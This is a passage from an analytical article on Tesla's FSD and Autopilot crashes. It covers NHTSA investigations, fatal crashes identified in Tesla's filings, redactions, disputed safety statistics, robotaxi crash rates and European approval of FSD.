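A second NHTSA investigation, begun in October 2024, has gone further. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. It must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that may be related. No recall has followed so far.

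FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software that is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed common conditions such as glare or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

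The simplest explanation is that the image lacked the information the network needed. Ambiguity and rarity explain the failure less well, because drivers agree that they should avoid the car in front, and low sun is common. Investigators could check whether the information was missing by showing people the recorded video. If they can see the vehicle ahead, the network failed to use information it had. If they can't, more training on the same cameras won't help much, and the remedy is another sensor, a lower speed or an earlier warning.

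Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The fatal crash is weak evidence about end-to-end driving. Tesla didn't release version 12 widely until early 2024, so the car was almost certainly running older software with a hand-written planner. The agency groups all versions of FSD together, which makes sense for a defect investigation but mixes two quite different designs.

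The true number of such crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened a separate audit after Tesla reported many crashes several months or more after they happened.

In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because FSD could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, according to TechRadar's *54,000 Tesla EVs recalled as full self-driving mode ignores stop signs*. Engineers had added this behavior as a feature and could switch it off, but if a network had learned the same behavior from human drivers, there would be no separate feature to switch off.

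The 2023 recall concerned Autopilot, Tesla's simpler combination of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and found a trend of avoidable crashes in which an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The remedy was stronger controls against misuse, which 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars had received by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Inattention was clearly a large part of the problem with Autopilot, but those figures can't be applied to FSD, which attempts turns and junctions that Autopilot leaves to the driver.

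### Two cars that stopped on the freeway

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases that the news site Electrek found in Tesla's filings. At about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025, a lorry rear-ended a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into another lorry. Just after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup truck hit another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died.

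A 2021 standing order requires carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla's reports give the status of both cars as "Verified Engaged" and their speed as zero. The company blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* points out that the public file on the Florida crash therefore doesn't show whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD.

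Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether these crashes involved end-to-end driving. If the cars were running Autopilot, the crashes are evidence about an older system.

Electrek suggests that the car may have braked hard for an obstacle that wasn't there, known as phantom braking, or that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system kept the car in its lane. In the second case, the designers may have intended the car to stop for an unresponsive driver, although stopping in a live freeway lane is dangerous.

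Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the stop, because averaging between braking and driving on would slow a car down but probably not stop it. A rare sight, such as an odd shadow or reflection, could trigger phantom braking. A wrong cue could then keep the car stopped, as happened in the NoCrash tests to networks that had learned that stopped cars stay stopped. Even if the software caused the stop, that wouldn't explain why the driver didn't press the accelerator.

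The most useful missing fact is how long each car had been stopped. Two seconds would leave even an alert driver little time to respond, while a minute would suggest that the driver was asleep, ill or unable to restart the car. The logs should also show whether the system had been warning an inattentive driver before it slowed down, what obstacle it had detected, and whether it planned to stay stopped once the road was clear. Rerunning the system on the same images with a false speed reading above zero would show whether it stayed stopped because the car was already stopped.

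The two crashes look very similar, but that may be coincidence. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports under the order, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, and among that many, some pairs will be similar by chance.

### Other fatal crashes

By 15 October 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes to Tesla's filings. Its reporters compare the city, month, vehicle and time in a filing with police and press accounts, and check that no other crash fits. The method is good for establishing that a system was active, but not what it did.

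The crash that points most clearly to FSD happened in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, in July 2025, when a 2019 Model 3 ran a stop sign and hit a car that was turning left. The other driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, died. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the police account did not mention driver assistance, while Tesla's filing lists it as verified engaged. The filing gives a speed of 4 mph, which Electrek interprets as a rolling stop.

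That would fit Mobileye's warning about copying common but incorrect behaviour. It would also fit a car that had stopped and then pulled out because the network missed the Honda, or a driver who had taken over seconds earlier. Speed data from the last ten seconds would show whether the car made a rolling stop or stopped fully and then started again, and the pedal data would show whether the driver had taken over.

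The table covers six of the other cases. The possible causes are inferences from the few details that are public.

| Crash | What Tesla's filing adds | Possible causes | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batavia, Illinois: left turn into the path of a pickup, passenger killed | Engaged during the turn | Hesitation between going and waiting, or a misjudged gap | Speed during the turn, and the pickup's predicted path |
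| Moraine, Ohio: motorcyclist killed at an intersection | Engaged; Tesla has video | Too few motorcycles in training, or an inattentive driver | Whether and when the system detected the motorcycle |
| Clute, Texas: car left the road and hit a park pool | Engaged at 104 mph | Driver pressing the accelerator, or a medical episode | Accelerator position |
| Vinemont, Alabama: car hit two trees | Engaged at 55 mph | Drift, misleading road edge, or driver steering | Planned path and force on the steering wheel |
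| Pattonsburg, Missouri: car hit a guardrail | Engaged at 73 mph | As above | As above |
| Vineland, New Jersey: car crossed the median | Engaged | As above | As above |

A left turn suggests that the car was using FSD, because Autopilot doesn't make turns at junctions. The four cars that left the road could have been using either system. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases with the same limitation. The filings show that one of the two systems was engaged, but redactions hide most other details.

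According to Electrek, Tesla has blacked out the description in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla says the details are confidential business information.

### What happened in Katy

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, crossed a lawn and broke through the wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but describing such software as "engaged" can be misleading.

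The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system. In *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, Condon (2026) writes that this suggests the software was not to blame. NHTSA is also examining the crash.

Because the driver blamed FSD, the case at first looked like stronger evidence against the software than most of those in the table. The accelerator pedal record in the NTSB's findings weakened that evidence. The same could happen with the Clute crash, where the car's speed of 104 mph also suggests that the driver was pressing the accelerator. The reporting order counts a system as "engaged" if it was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. A car at 70 mph covers more than 900 metres in that time, so an "engaged"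 system may have had no part in the final manoeuvre.

Electrek concludes instead that crash details become public when they clear the software and stay hidden when they might not. The complaint is fair, because if only the favourable cases are released, the known cases will make the system look better than it is, just as a list of unexplained deaths makes it look worse.

Investigators with full access can usually explain a crash in more detail than by blaming either the car or the driver. In a Philadelphia crash involving Ford's BlueCruise, another Level 2 system, the NTSB found that the driver failed to react to stopped vehicles because of substance use and because the driver was disengaged from driving, probably due to a phone and too much trust in the automation. The car was also travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. At the legal speed, its collision avoidance system would have been more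 likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

### The published crash rates

Tesla has promoted FSD as far safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Blumenthal object to claims of "10x safer" and "85% less crashes" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They list several problems with the comparison, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation.

Tesla counted crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which include many milder crashes. If airbags deployed in half of all towed cars, this mismatch alone would make a system of average safety look twice as safe as average. Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.

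A third problem is timing. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, compared with 30 seconds in NHTSA's order, and neither window establishes whether FSD caused the crash. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over six seconds before hitting it, Tesla's figures leave the crash out. The 30-second window has the opposite fault, because it includes crashes like the one in Katy.

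The most serious crashes may also be missing, because a car can't send its data if the crash destroys its communications equipment. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate their own crash rates. Even a perfect comparison would depend on how well drivers supervise FSD and which roads they choose to use it on.

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, have a much worse published record. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for average drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. At that rate, the robotaxis would have had three or four crashes, so 14 is unlikely to be bad luck.

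The definition of a crash is a more likely source of error. Robotaxi operators have to report minor contacts that a human driver might never report, including some that other drivers cause. City streets also produce more small collisions than motorways. Fortune (2026) put the robotaxis' crash rate at four to eight times that of human drivers, a wide range because the result depends heavily on the benchmark. These figures are a reason for concern, but they don't show that robotaxis are four times as likely as human drivers to injure someone.

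On 9 October, NHTSA also opened a review of a petition about alleged speeding by the robotaxis in active school zones. The review covers roughly 1,000 vehicles. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

The most careful comparison is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees. They found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from human crash rates in the same cities. No supervisor was there to prevent crashes, so the result reflects the system's own driving. The distance is still too short to establish a death rate. Waymo's design also uses lidar, radar and separate checks, so the result provides little evidence about steering from cameras alone.

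### What European regulators see

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA mostly examines a driving system after something has gone wrong. In Europe, an authority must approve the system before it goes on sale. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems. A vote on EU-wide approval was expected in October.

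The Dutch authority has reviewed safety evidence that American regulators don't routinely receive in advance. But Popa reports that the authority kept its review confidential at Tesla's request, as a commercial secret. Outside researchers can't check whether the tests included low sun, a turn-only lane that conflicts with the route, or a driver who fails to respond on a motorway.
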